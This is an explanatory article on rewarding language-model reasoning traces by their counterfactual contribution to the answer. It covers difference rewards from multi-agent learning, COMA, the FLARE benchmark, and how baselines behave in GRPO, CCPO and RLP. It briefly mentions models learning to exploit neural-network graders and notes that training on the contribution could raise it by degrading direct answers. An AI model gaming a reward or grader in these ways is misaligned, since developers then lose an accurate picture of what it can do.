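# Rewarding reasoning only for what it adds to a counterfactual answer

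## Why a right answer says little about the reasoning before it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual reward depends on the final answer alone. A counterfactual reward for reasoning rewards the working only for how much it improves on the answer the same model would have given without it. The idea comes from multi-agent learning, where a *difference reward* gives an agent the team's result minus what the team would have achieved without that agent's action. The case for a counterfactual reward rests on a weakness in the usual reward, which comes from how the training update is calculated.

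### From reward to update

The working before a model's answer is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. OpenAI writes in the system card for its 2026 model GPT-5.6 that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, often at length. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its training method in more detail. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers started from a model with no special training in reasoning and gave it a template that asked for a trace inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program then checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the code against test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for using the tags correctly, but the content of the trace did not affect the score. The researchers chose not to use a second neural network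 as the grader, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. So a reward of this kind, called an *outcome reward*, can teach a model to solve problems, but the higher accuracy doesn't show whether the model has learned to reason in the text it writes.

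Some notation helps here. Let x be the question, z the trace, y the final answer and R the outcome reward, which is 1 if y is right and 0 if it is wrong. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), one at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote yields π(z, y | x), the probability of the whole response. The standard learning rule goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In today's notation it reads:

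change in parameters = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(z, y | x)

The last factor is the direction to move the model's parameters to make this response more likely. The learning rate α scales the step, and the middle factor determines whether the step goes forwards or backwards, and how far. Williams proved that updates of this form, on average, move the parameters towards higher expected reward. Methods built on this rule are called *policy gradient* methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares them to supervised learning with the model's own outputs as labels, weighted by how well they turned out.

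The number b is the *baseline*, and R − b is the *advantage*. A baseline reduces noise. If the model always gets a question right and b = 0, every sampled response receives a push of +1. Because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of one right response lowers that of the other right responses. These pushes cancel over many samples but not within a single batch, so the parameters change randomly for no gain. Setting b = 1 removes these random changes. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition: a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the response it is applied to.

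A good baseline is roughly the reward the model can expect on that question. Older methods trained a second large model to estimate this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Choi and colleagues count GRPO and its variants among the most widely used algorithms for this kind of training, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train specialist models for separate domains.

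Suppose the model writes four responses and only the second is wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75, so the advantages are +0.25, −0.75, +0.25 and +0.25. Including each response's own reward in the mean changes only the size of the step, even though it seems to break the condition on baselines, because each advantage is three quarters of the difference between that response's reward and the average of the other three. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

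The original formula also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 in this group, and averages the update over the length of the response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others, and that averaging over length reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong response. An advantage of −0.75 comes to −0.0075 per token in a response of 100 tokens, but −0.00075 in a response of 1,000. DeepSeek's model wrote longer responses as training went on, and part of that growth may therefore come from the formula rather than from a need to think for longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how such training distributes credit, Zhang (2026) writes the GRPO advantage as reward minus group mean, and even this simpler formula has the difficulty that matters most for reasoning.

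### One advantage for every token

In the update rule, log π(z, y | x) splits into one term per token, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The same advantage multiplies every term, so the rule does not distinguish tokens that helped solve the problem from others in the same response.

Suppose the first of the four responses restates the question, carries out the decisive calculation and gives the answer. Each token in the restatement gets +0.25, and so does each token in the calculation. If the wrong response set the problem up correctly and made a mistake in the last line, each token in the correct set-up gets −0.75, the same as each token in the mistake. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the example of "Let me think" receiving the same update as "23+45=68".

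*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines credit assignment as working out which actions are responsible for the observed rewards. The *credit problem* is that this is hard to do for a long response when the only reward is a single right or wrong. Zhang puts a typical response at around 500 tokens for school arithmetic and around 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME. Khandoga and colleagues blanked out 13,737 short spans of working, one at a time, in solutions to school mathematics problems. In 3.5% of cases, the model's probability for the answer went up, which means the span had been doing harm. Giving every token in a successful response equal credit makes these harmful spans more likely too.

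Averaging over many samples partly corrects this, which is why the method works as well as it does. If restating the question is equally common in right and wrong responses, the pushes it receives cancel out. Suppose all four responses in the example open with the same restatement. The net push on it is 0.25 − 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0. A calculation that tends to lead to right answers gets a positive total. The updates are still noisy, because each one mixes the useful signal with many accidental pushes. Zhang considers uniform credit crude but workable for a single stretch of reasoning, and much less workable for agents whose tasks run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

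Because the pushes cancel, however, the restatement stays as common as it was. Outcome rewards don't discourage text that has no effect on the answer.

Three of the four responses are right, but all four contain a trace, so averaging within the group also cannot show how many the model would have got right without one.

In theory, ordinary reinforcement learning can discourage useless thought under conditions that DeepSeek's training did not meet. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) models thinking as a set of actions that earn no reward and change nothing in the outside world. It proves that an idealised learner will switch from acting to thinking only where the thought leads to higher expected reward. That learner may act immediately if it prefers, and its reward shrinks with every step of delay, so a pointless thought lowers the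 reward. DeepSeek's template asked for a trace on every question, so the model could never compare thinking with not thinking, and the GRPO advantage doesn't penalise delay. Experiments have since found that outcome rewards can leave traces unused.

### Paying for the difference

The proposal adds the missing comparison to the reward. Suppose a model gets a question right 80% of the time when it writes a trace and 70% of the time when it answers directly. The average outcome reward is 0.80 with a trace and would be 0.70 without one, so the trace adds only 0.10.

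An answer to the same question with no trace is a *direct answer*. It is one kind of *counterfactual answer*, the answer that the model would have given had the trace, or some part of it, been absent or different. Let R0 be the outcome of the counterfactual answer. The *contribution* of the trace is then

D = R − R0

and training rewards D where it used to reward R. With one response of each kind, sampled separately, there are four possible cases:

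| With the trace | Direct answer | D | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 | 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% |
| right | wrong | +1 | 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% |
| wrong | right | −1 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% |

The average of D is correct, at 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10, but no single pair gives that value. D is zero in 62% of pairs and negative in 14%, although the trace helps on average. Replacing R0 with its average over many direct answers makes D less noisy. Every right response on this question then scores 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, every wrong one scores −0.70, and the mean is still 0.10.

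It is easy to get many current models to answer directly, without reasoning first. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how this works in the Qwen3 models. The software inserts an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, and the model, whose training included this format, goes straight to its answer. DeepSeek-V4 also offers a mode without thinking alongside its reasoning modes.

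Real contributions can be far larger than 0.10. Hanna and Corrado gave eleven language models sums of five four-digit numbers, once without any working and once with the correct partial sums written after the question. Qwen2.5-7B went from 5% to 96%, a contribution of 0.91, and the smallest gain was 0.28. The experimenters wrote the working, so these figures measure how much a good trace helps the models, which may be more than their own traces would. By contrast, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained models on some puzzle tasks where learning to answer directly raised accuracy about as much as learning to answer with a trace. On such tasks, D would average close to zero, even if the working looked sensible.

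A single step's contribution is the outcome with the full trace minus the outcome when that step is missing or altered and the rest stays. It can't be found by dividing the whole trace's contribution among the steps. If the trace in the running example reaches the key number twice, by two separate methods, the model is still right 80% of the time when either calculation is removed, but only 70% of the time when both are. Each calculation therefore contributes nothing on its own, while the pair contributes 0.10. A single step's contribution can also exceed the whole trace's, if removing one line makes the trace so misleading that the model does worse than it would with no trace. A reward can therefore measure the whole trace's value correctly without showing how much each step contributed.

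People who favour paying for contribution hope for three things, and each needs a test.

Subtracting the reward that the model would have earned anyway should make learning less noisy on easy questions, where it makes up most of the reward. But in the running example, R0 averages 0.70 whatever trace the model writes, so it looks much like a baseline, and GRPO already has one. Does subtracting R0 as well change any update? And when R0 comes from a few sampled answers, does subtracting it remove noise or add more?

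A model that gets no reward for unnecessary reasoning might learn to answer easy questions directly and reason only on hard ones. Developers currently manage length in other ways, such as the separate length penalties that DeepSeek-V4's training applied to each of its modes. D has no such penalty. A trace of 100 tokens and a trace of 10,000 tokens score the same if both raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, so it is unclear what would push the model to keep its traces short.

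A trace is faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the answer. Yu and colleagues point out that checking or monitoring a model by reading its traces works only if the answer actually depends on what the trace contains. A positive D is evidence that having the trace made a right answer more likely. Does training on D also favour traces that accurately report how the model reached its answer?

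## Difference rewards in multi-agent learning

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), working at NASA's Ames Research Center, set out the theory behind difference rewards in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They had in mind large systems, such as satellite constellations or network routers, in which each agent learns by reinforcement with little or no central control. The designer cares about one number for the whole system, the team reward G, and has to choose a private reward for each agent so that agents pursuing their private rewards also raise G.

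The simplest choice is to give every agent the team reward G, so no agent can gain by making the team do worse. But in a team of a hundred, an agent's reward depends mostly on the other ninety-nine, so a useful action is often followed by a low reward. An outcome reward creates much the same problem for tokens in a reasoning trace, because they all receive the same advantage.

### Alignment and signal

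Let a stand for the actions of all the agents together, aᵢ for the action of agent i, and a₋ᵢ for everyone else's. A system is *factored* if, with a₋ᵢ held fixed, any change of aᵢ that raises agent i's private reward also raises G, and any change that lowers it lowers G. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, consider private rewards of the form

gᵢ(a) = G(a) − H(a₋ᵢ)

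where H can be any function of the other agents' actions. Suppose agent i switches to another action, which turns a into a′. H keeps its value, so it cancels:

gᵢ(a′) − gᵢ(a) = [G(a′) − H(a₋ᵢ)] − [G(a) − H(a₋ᵢ)] = G(a′) − G(a)

The private reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team reward, so every difference of this form is factored. The guarantee covers only one agent's change at a time. That change may still lower other agents' private rewards, and a team that no single agent can improve may do better if several agents change together.

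The other property a private reward needs is *learnability*, which is how much the reward responds to the agent's own action (the signal) compared with everyone else's actions (the noise). A reward that depended only on the agent's own action would have no noise, but it usually wouldn't be factored. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of two agents who each choose a number, with G the product of the two. A larger number increases G only when the other agent's number is positive, so no reward that ignores the other agent can be right for both signs.

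Dividing the team reward evenly works badly because it can reward an agent for lowering the team's total. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated 168 agents who each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the team, which peaks at six visitors. The sixth visitor raises a night's value from 2.17 to 2.21, and the seventh lowers it to 2.18. A difference reward gives each visitor the change they cause, about +0.03 for the sixth and −0.03 for the seventh. An even share of the night's value gives the seventh visitor 0.31, so it doesn't discourage them from coming.

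In a typical run, after 2,000 weeks, the agents on even shares had spread themselves uniformly over the week, about 24 a night, for an average team reward of 3.25. The average was 6.01 when every agent received G as its reward. With difference rewards it was 13.05, because 132 agents crowded into a single night and left exactly six on each of the others. The agents rewarded with G eventually found the best arrangement, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the agents on difference rewards.

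### Subtracting a fixed action or an average one

H could be almost anything, but two choices became standard. The *wonderful life utility* subtracts what the team reward would have been if the agent had taken a fixed action, such as doing nothing. It is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never existed. The *aristocrat utility* subtracts the average team reward over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how often it takes each.

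Suppose two packing robots and one sorting robot work in a warehouse, and G is the number of crates they send out. Each packer either packs ten crates or stands idle, with equal probability. The sorter is equally likely to help, which adds two crates plus one for each working packer, or to get in the way, which loses one crate. For the wonderful life utility, the sorter's fixed action is to stand idle, which neither adds nor loses crates.

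| Packers at work | G: helps / in the way | Wonderful life: helps / in the way | Aristocrat: helps / in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 / −1 | +2 / −1 | +1.5 / −1.5 |
| one | 13 / 9 | +3 / −1 | +2 / −2 |
| both | 24 / 19 | +4 / −1 | +2.5 / −2.5 |

With one packer at work, for example, the aristocrat utility for helping is 13 minus the average of 13 and 9, which is 2. The shared reward is higher for getting in the way of two working packers (19) than for helping one (13). Under either difference reward, helping always earns more than getting in the way.

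Tumer and Wolpert's measure of learnability is, in simplified form, the gap between the average rewards of two actions divided by the spread that the other agents cause. Here the gap between helping and getting in the way is 4 crates under all three rewards. The spread (the square root of the average variance) is about 7.4 under the shared reward, 0.5 under the wonderful life utility and 0.35 under the aristocrat utility, so learnability is roughly 0.5, 8 and 11. Tumer and Wolpert found that, under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any difference reward. They also tested the aristocrat utility with 100 agents that each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, with the goal of making the devices' errors cancel out. The agents with the aristocrat utility did best, and those with the shared reward had trouble learning at all.

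The average can be hard to compute, however, while the wonderful life utility needs only one counterfactual and often does well enough. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each choose a bin for one item, aiming to use as few bins as possible. The agents ended up using 3.3 bins on average under the wonderful life utility and 7.8 under the shared reward.

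The choice of fixed action affects how well the agents learn, even though every choice gives a factored reward. In another of their experiments, each agent picked three of four music formats. Comparing its choice with "no formats", which amounts to removing the agent, worked worse than comparing it with "all four formats". So removing the agent is not always the best comparison for training, even though it is the most natural one.

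The designer can compute these utilities without running the system again, by changing one agent's entry in the record of what happened and evaluating G on the edited record. Wolpert and Tumer regard this as a strength, because it requires no knowledge of how the system would have evolved. But if an agent's action influences what happens later, their proof of factoredness requires the designer to also overwrite everything the action can influence, which they call its *effect set*.

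### COMA: predicting the counterfactual

Editing the record works only if the designer has a formula for G. Otherwise someone has to run a simulator again for each agent, and some environments can't return to an earlier moment. The strategy game StarCraft is one of them. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the extra runs with predictions. Their method, COMA, trains a neural network called a *critic* alongside the agents. Its inputs are the state of the game and every agent's action, and its output Q estimates the return, meaning the total reward the team will go on to collect. The credit of agent i is

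Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) × Q(s, a₋ᵢ, b)

where s is the state, the sum runs over every action b open to agent i, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that the agent takes it. The teammates' actions stay as they were. COMA's credit is therefore an aristocrat utility built from predicted returns.

With one packer in the warehouse, an accurate critic predicts 13 for helping and 9 for getting in the way. If the sorter helps half the time, the average prediction is 11, so helping earns 13 − 11 = +2. Once it helps 90% of the time, the average is 12.6, so helping earns only +0.4 and getting in the way earns −3.6. The credit for an action shrinks as the agent takes it more often, and Foerster and colleagues link this to COMA's steadier training.

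COMA also removes the need to choose a fixed action. Earlier researchers had preferred fixed actions because the average depends on the agent's policy, which in turn depends on the utility that contains the average. This circularity does no harm in policy gradient training, because subtracting the average does not change the expected update.

The critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs, so it needs only one output for each of the agent's own actions. With eight agents and 20 actions each, it needs 20 outputs instead of one for each of the 25.6 billion combinations of actions. A single pass through the network then gives every Q-value in the formula.

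Foerster and colleagues ran COMA 35 times on each of four StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent. On average, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games. A version with the same kind of critic that subtracted an ordinary estimate of the state's value won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. The counterfactual term seems to help, although the 95% intervals overlap in three of the four battles. Since StarCraft doesn't allow replays, the researchers couldn't check whether individual actions received the correct credit.

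In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), Castellini, Devlin and colleagues compared COMA with exact difference rewards in two small grid worlds with known reward formulas. In one, agents spread out to cover landmarks; in the other, they chase a randomly moving prey. COMA did well on the landmark task with three agents but fell behind with more, while exact difference rewards kept working as the team grew. With five or eight agents chasing prey, COMA did worse than agents that each learned separately from the shared reward. Castellini and colleagues point to COMA's averaging step, which needs accurate values for actions that the agents rarely take, because the critic has the least training data for those actions.

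### FLARE: checking credit by replay

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents FLARE, a simulator for checking credit directly. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire spreading over a 64 × 64 grid. At every step, each agent chooses one of 20 actions, which combine a move with a way of fighting the fire. All eight share one reward, the negative of the burning added in that step. FLARE can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay it with different actions under the same random draws.

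To compute an agent's difference reward, the simulator deletes the firefighting work that agent did in the current step, keeps everyone else's, and advances the fire by one step. The reward is the burning that the agent's work prevented. An agent gets no reward for repeating a teammate's treatment of the same cells. It also gets no reward for a move by itself, but the learning algorithm adds up later rewards, so the agent gets credit for moving to where its work becomes useful.

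The replays with and without the agent's work must share the same random draws, because the fire spreads partly by chance. If they used different draws, the difference between them would mostly measure luck. In a test on 32 saved moments under an earlier version of the rules, independent draws made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger. They also made 47% of the values negative, although firefighting in FLARE can never increase the burning.

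Moghaddasi trained teams with a standard algorithm, multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO), using four signals and eight runs for each. Every trained team fought the same thirty new fires. The burn score is how long cells burned, averaged over the map, so a lower score is better.

| Training signal | What each agent receives | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team reward | 26.6% |
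| Local reward | A count of the cells it treats on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward | The burning its own work prevents in that step | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | The estimate of a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

Difference rewards beat both the shared and the local reward in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. The local reward also gives each agent its own feedback, so individual feedback can't explain the whole gain. But the local reward counts work near the fire even when that work saves nothing. The advantage remained when the rules on water and firebreaks changed. Under both changes, the burn score was 11.3% with difference rewards and 21.2% with the shared reward.

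Learned credit did no better than the shared reward, partly because of a technical problem. In four of the eight runs, the policy stopped learning because all its action scores had passed a fixed limit. Removing the limit kept most policies learning, but the burn score was still 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for shared-reward runs trained alongside. Also training the critic on replayed outcomes of untaken actions lowered the score only to 26.9%.

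Moghaddasi then tested four of the critics. From a sample of saved moments, the simulator tried each of an agent's 20 actions and ran the fire to its end, using the same 16 sets of random draws for every action. The critics predicted the team's return well, accounting for 91% to 95% of its variation, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. With 64 replays per action at earlier moments in the fires, the factor was 20 to 42. The factor grows with more replays because they reduce the noise that inflates the measured credit, so even these figures probably understate the error.

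The warehouse shows how a critic can predict returns well and still get credit wrong. A critic that ignores the sorter and predicts 0.5, 11 or 21.5 crates, depending on how many packers are at work, accounts for 93% of the variation in G, yet it gives the sorter zero credit whatever the sorter does. FLARE's critics made the opposite error and gave too much credit. Prediction accuracy is a weak test of credit in both cases, because when most of the variation comes from elsewhere, a critic can predict the total accurately without capturing the small differences between one agent's actions.

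The size of the error may matter less for training than it appears. MAPPO rescales credit within each batch, so if a critic exaggerated all credit equally, the rescaling would remove the exaggeration. Ranking the actions in the wrong order would harm training, but the replays were too noisy to determine whether the critics did so, even with 256 replays per action for one critic. There is indirect evidence of a problem, because each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with median correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, and so did untrained critics of the same design.

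### From a team to a reasoning trace

A reasoning model has no separate agents, but the whole trace or a single step in it can be treated as an agent to separate its contribution from that of the rest of the output.

| In a team | Crediting the whole trace | Crediting one step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The trace | The step |
| Its teammates | The writing of the final answer | The other steps and the final answer |
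| Team reward G | Outcome reward R | Outcome reward R |
| Null action | An empty trace | The step missing or altered |
| Replay | Generating a direct answer | Restarting from the text before the step |

On this reading, the contribution D = R − R0 is a wonderful life utility with the empty trace as its fixed action. GRPO already computes something close to an aristocrat utility, since the group mean estimates the model's average reward on the question. In the running example, a correct response scores 0.30 against the empty trace and 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 against the model's average response with a trace.

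Replay is much easier with text than in StarCraft. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that communicate only in writing. If the written record contains everything that later agents will read, restoring it up to some point restores the whole state of the team. The experimenter can then replace one message and let the team continue to a final result. Random components are not a problem as long as the experimenter resamples them. The method is no longer guaranteed to work if something outside the record affects what follows.

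A single reasoning model that works only in text meets this condition, because with fixed weights and sampling settings, the question and the text so far determine the probability of every possible next token. A model that uses tools may not meet it, for example if an earlier command changed a database that the replay doesn't restore.

In one of Chen and colleagues' teams, one agent writes a plan and the other writes the solution, much like a trace followed by an answer. They ranked alternative messages in this team by running each one to the end four times. The ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 separate runs, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs had a correlation of only 0.29. When they trained the team on credit from the replays, it scored 8.3 points higher on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, than with the stronger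 of two rival methods. Running the counterfactual therefore worked better than predicting it for text, as it did in FLARE. But text replays need averaging, because Chen and colleagues drew each continuation independently, whereas FLARE's shared draws removed most of the luck from a single comparison.

The analogy is imperfect because a model writes each step of a trace with the earlier steps in view. The packers act at the same moment as the sorter, so it makes sense to hold their actions fixed. But if someone deletes a step from a trace and keeps the rest, the later steps were still influenced by it. The subtracted term then depends on the step itself, so the two-line proof no longer applies.

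Suppose a trace calculates a number and later restates it. The model is right 80% of the time with the original calculation and 75% of the time without it, so the calculation's credit is 0.05. If the model instead writes the calculation in a way that leads it not to restate the number, it might be right 78% of the time with the calculation and 40% without it. The credit rises to 0.38 while accuracy falls. Wolpert and Tumer's theorem requires overwriting the step's whole effect set, but this doesn't help because the effect set includes the final answer, so there would be nothing left to score.

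Restarting from the text before the step restores the guarantee, since the new continuation depends only on what came earlier. But this requires generating more text, and the credit then includes everything the step led the model to write afterwards. Chen and colleagues warn that using an empty message as the replacement changes what later agents read, so the credit includes the value of having any message there at all. This added value is the same for every alternative at a given point, so their order doesn't change. But it varies from point to point, so it can distort a comparison between an early step and a late one.

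The other difficulty is that a reasoning model uses the same weights to write the trace, the answer that follows it and the direct answer that serves as the counterfactual. The agents in COMA and FLARE also share a network, but in FLARE the simulator determines how the fire spreads when an agent does nothing. When the weights are fixed, a trace can raise D only by raising R, but training can also raise D by lowering R0. If training lowers direct accuracy from 70% to 50% and leaves accuracy with a trace at 80%, the average contribution rises from 0.10 to 0.30, although the model solves no more problems than before.

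## What the subtraction does to learning

Training on D could improve a model's traces, lower its direct accuracy or change nothing, depending on how R0 enters the update. In the simplest design, the model answers the question directly in a separate run, and the training software subtracts that answer's score from R as a plain number. On average, the model then learns what it would have learned from R alone. The subtraction can still make the updates more or less noisy, and several common additions to this design change what the model learns.

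### Why the average update stays the same

The proof assumes that, for a given question x, R0 is statistically independent of the sampled response. This is true if the model writes the direct answer in a separate run that doesn't include the trace. The proof also assumes that training treats R0 as a constant, so no part of the update comes from differentiating R0.

Replacing R with R − R0 in the update rule adds one term. Writing E for the average over everything the model might write in reply to x, the average of the new term is

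−E[R0 × ∇ log π(z, y | x)] = −E[R0] × E[∇ log π(z, y | x)]

Independence is what allows the average of the product to split into a product of averages. The last factor is a sum over all possible responses, and since ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, it comes to

Σ π × ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The extra term is therefore zero on average, whatever the value of R0. The same argument works for the tokens of the trace alone.

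Suppose a model can write only two traces for a question. It writes trace A 60% of the time and is then right 90% of the time. It writes trace B 40% of the time and is then right 65% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 80%, as in the running example. A single parameter controls the choice, and ∇ log π is +0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. The average update is

- with R: 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.65 × (−0.6) = 0.060
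- with R − 0.70: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.05) × (−0.6) = 0.060

The subtraction gives trace B a negative contribution of −0.05, but it doesn't make B lose probability any faster. B was already losing probability under R because trace A received a higher reward.

The same holds if both traces do harm. Suppose the model is right 65% of the time after A and 60% after B, with direct accuracy still at 70%. Both rewards give an average update of 0.012 towards A. Both traces now have a negative average D, but the model can only choose between them, so training favours the less harmful one. If every response has to contain a trace, subtracting R0 can't teach the model to stop writing traces.

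Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, prove the same result for a pair of language models, a Thinker that writes the reasoning and a Solver that writes the answer. Their method, CCPO, gives the Thinker the pair's result minus the result of the Solver working alone. Their Theorem 4.3 also identifies the baseline that makes the updates least noisy:

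b* = E[‖g‖² × R] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g is the gradient ∇ log π for the Thinker's text and ‖g‖² is its squared length, so b* is an average of the reward that gives more weight to responses with large gradients. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward, b* is the mean reward with a trace. The direct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so R0 is a good baseline only if it is close to b*, and Li and colleagues don't assume that it always is.

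Some experimental evidence supports the claim that the baseline matters little to what a model learns. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant. With a constant of 0, only right responses produce updates, and with a constant of 1, only wrong ones do. On science questions, with 8 or 1,024 training examples, both versions reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO. The paper notes that other researchers had found a benefit from learning from wrong responses alone, and that clipping in GRPO can introduce a bias. Clipping limits how far an update can move each token's probability, and the limit depends on the sign of the advantage. A baseline that changes the sign can therefore have a small effect that the proof leaves out.

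### One R0 per question cancels in GRPO

GRPO removes the subtraction in every group, not only on average. Suppose four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the model is right 60% of the time when it answers the question directly.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| R − 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Advantage from either | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

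Subtracting 0.6 from every reward also lowers the mean by 0.6, so the advantages stay the same. This holds even when the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, because shifting all the rewards equally doesn't change their spread. The original formula includes this division, as does *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), which studies when models should reason. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough* that subtracting any number that is the same for every response to a question leaves the advantages unchanged. In their method, TraceLift, one model writes reasoning for a second, frozen model, and the reward includes the second model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it.

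The cancellation has a surprising consequence for one of the best-known rewards of this type. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, train a model on ordinary text. At a chosen position the model writes a thought c, and the reward compares two predictions of the next token:

r(c) = log p(next token | context, c) − log p̄(next token | context)

The second term is the "no-think" baseline. It comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts the same token without a thought. With G thoughts at one position and a mean reward of r̄, the advantage of thought i is

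Aᵢ = G / (G − 1) × (r(cᵢ) − r̄)

All the thoughts at a position share the same context and the same next token, so the no-think term is the same number for each of them. It appears once in r(cᵢ) and once in r̄, and drops out:

Aᵢ = G / (G − 1) × (log p(next token | context, cᵢ) − the group's mean of the same quantity)

The no-think baseline therefore affects no update in the published algorithm. No other step reintroduces it, since the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation and clips changes in token probabilities rather than rewards. The appendix mentions clipping advantages once, but that would happen after the baseline had cancelled.

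In a numerical example from the same appendix, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, so each makes the prediction worse than no thought would. Their advantages are −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33. If the no-think term had been lower by 1, the rewards would have been 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. All four thoughts would then have helped, but their advantages would have been the same. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that making the least harmful thought more likely is still correct, because it raises the average reward. That is true, but the algorithm requires every thought to contain at least one token, so the model can't learn to skip thinking.

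Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't report a run without the baseline. Their closest test varies how quickly the copy follows the model. Across four settings, the benchmark average ranged from 38.82% to 39.54%, which they describe as a curve with a clear peak. If their code matches the published algorithm, this setting can't have affected training, and the 0.7-point range is more likely to be ordinary variation between runs. RLP's improvement over the original model, which scored 34.03%, would then have to come from the rest of the method, such as rewarding thoughts by the probability they give to the next token.

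The baseline cancels out of the advantages only if every response in the group shares it. In CCPO, each of the Thinker's responses has its own separately sampled Solver-only answer. If all four responses to a question are right, GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. But if the four Solver-only answers are right, wrong, right and right, the values of D are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are −0.25, +0.75, −0.25 and −0.25. The second response is strongly reinforced because an unrelated Solver-only answer was wrong. When Solver-only accuracy is 70%, four separate answers disagree about 75% of the time, so this would happen often. These effects average out over many groups, but they add noise to individual updates.

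Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reward that shrinks slightly as the trace gets longer. When every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only slightly, but the division makes the advantages as large as those in a group with both right and wrong answers. The paper's solution is to drop the division. Averaging many direct answers separately for each trace would have the same problem, because the division would enlarge the small differences left between the averages. A developer can avoid this by using a single average for the whole group, but then the subtraction doesn't change the advantages.

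### How much noise it removes

The noise in an update is its average squared size minus the square of its average. All valid baselines give the same average, so only the squared size matters for comparing them. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward, this is proportional to the mean squared advantage. Let p be the accuracy with a trace and q the direct accuracy, and let R0 be the average of m sampled direct answers. Then

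mean squared advantage = p(1 − p) + (p − q)² + q(1 − q) / m

The first term is the noise that remains with the best constant baseline. The second is the cost of subtracting a number centred on q instead of p, and the third comes from luck in the direct answers. For a model that is right 80% of the time with a trace:

| What training subtracts | Direct accuracy 70% | Direct accuracy 10% |
|---|---|---|
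| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One sampled direct answer | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| The average of many direct answers | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| The mean reward with a trace | 0.16 | 0.16 |

GRPO has to estimate the mean reward from a small group, which adds a little variance. Averaging the other three responses in a group of four gives 0.21, and averaging the other 15 in a group of 16 gives 0.17.

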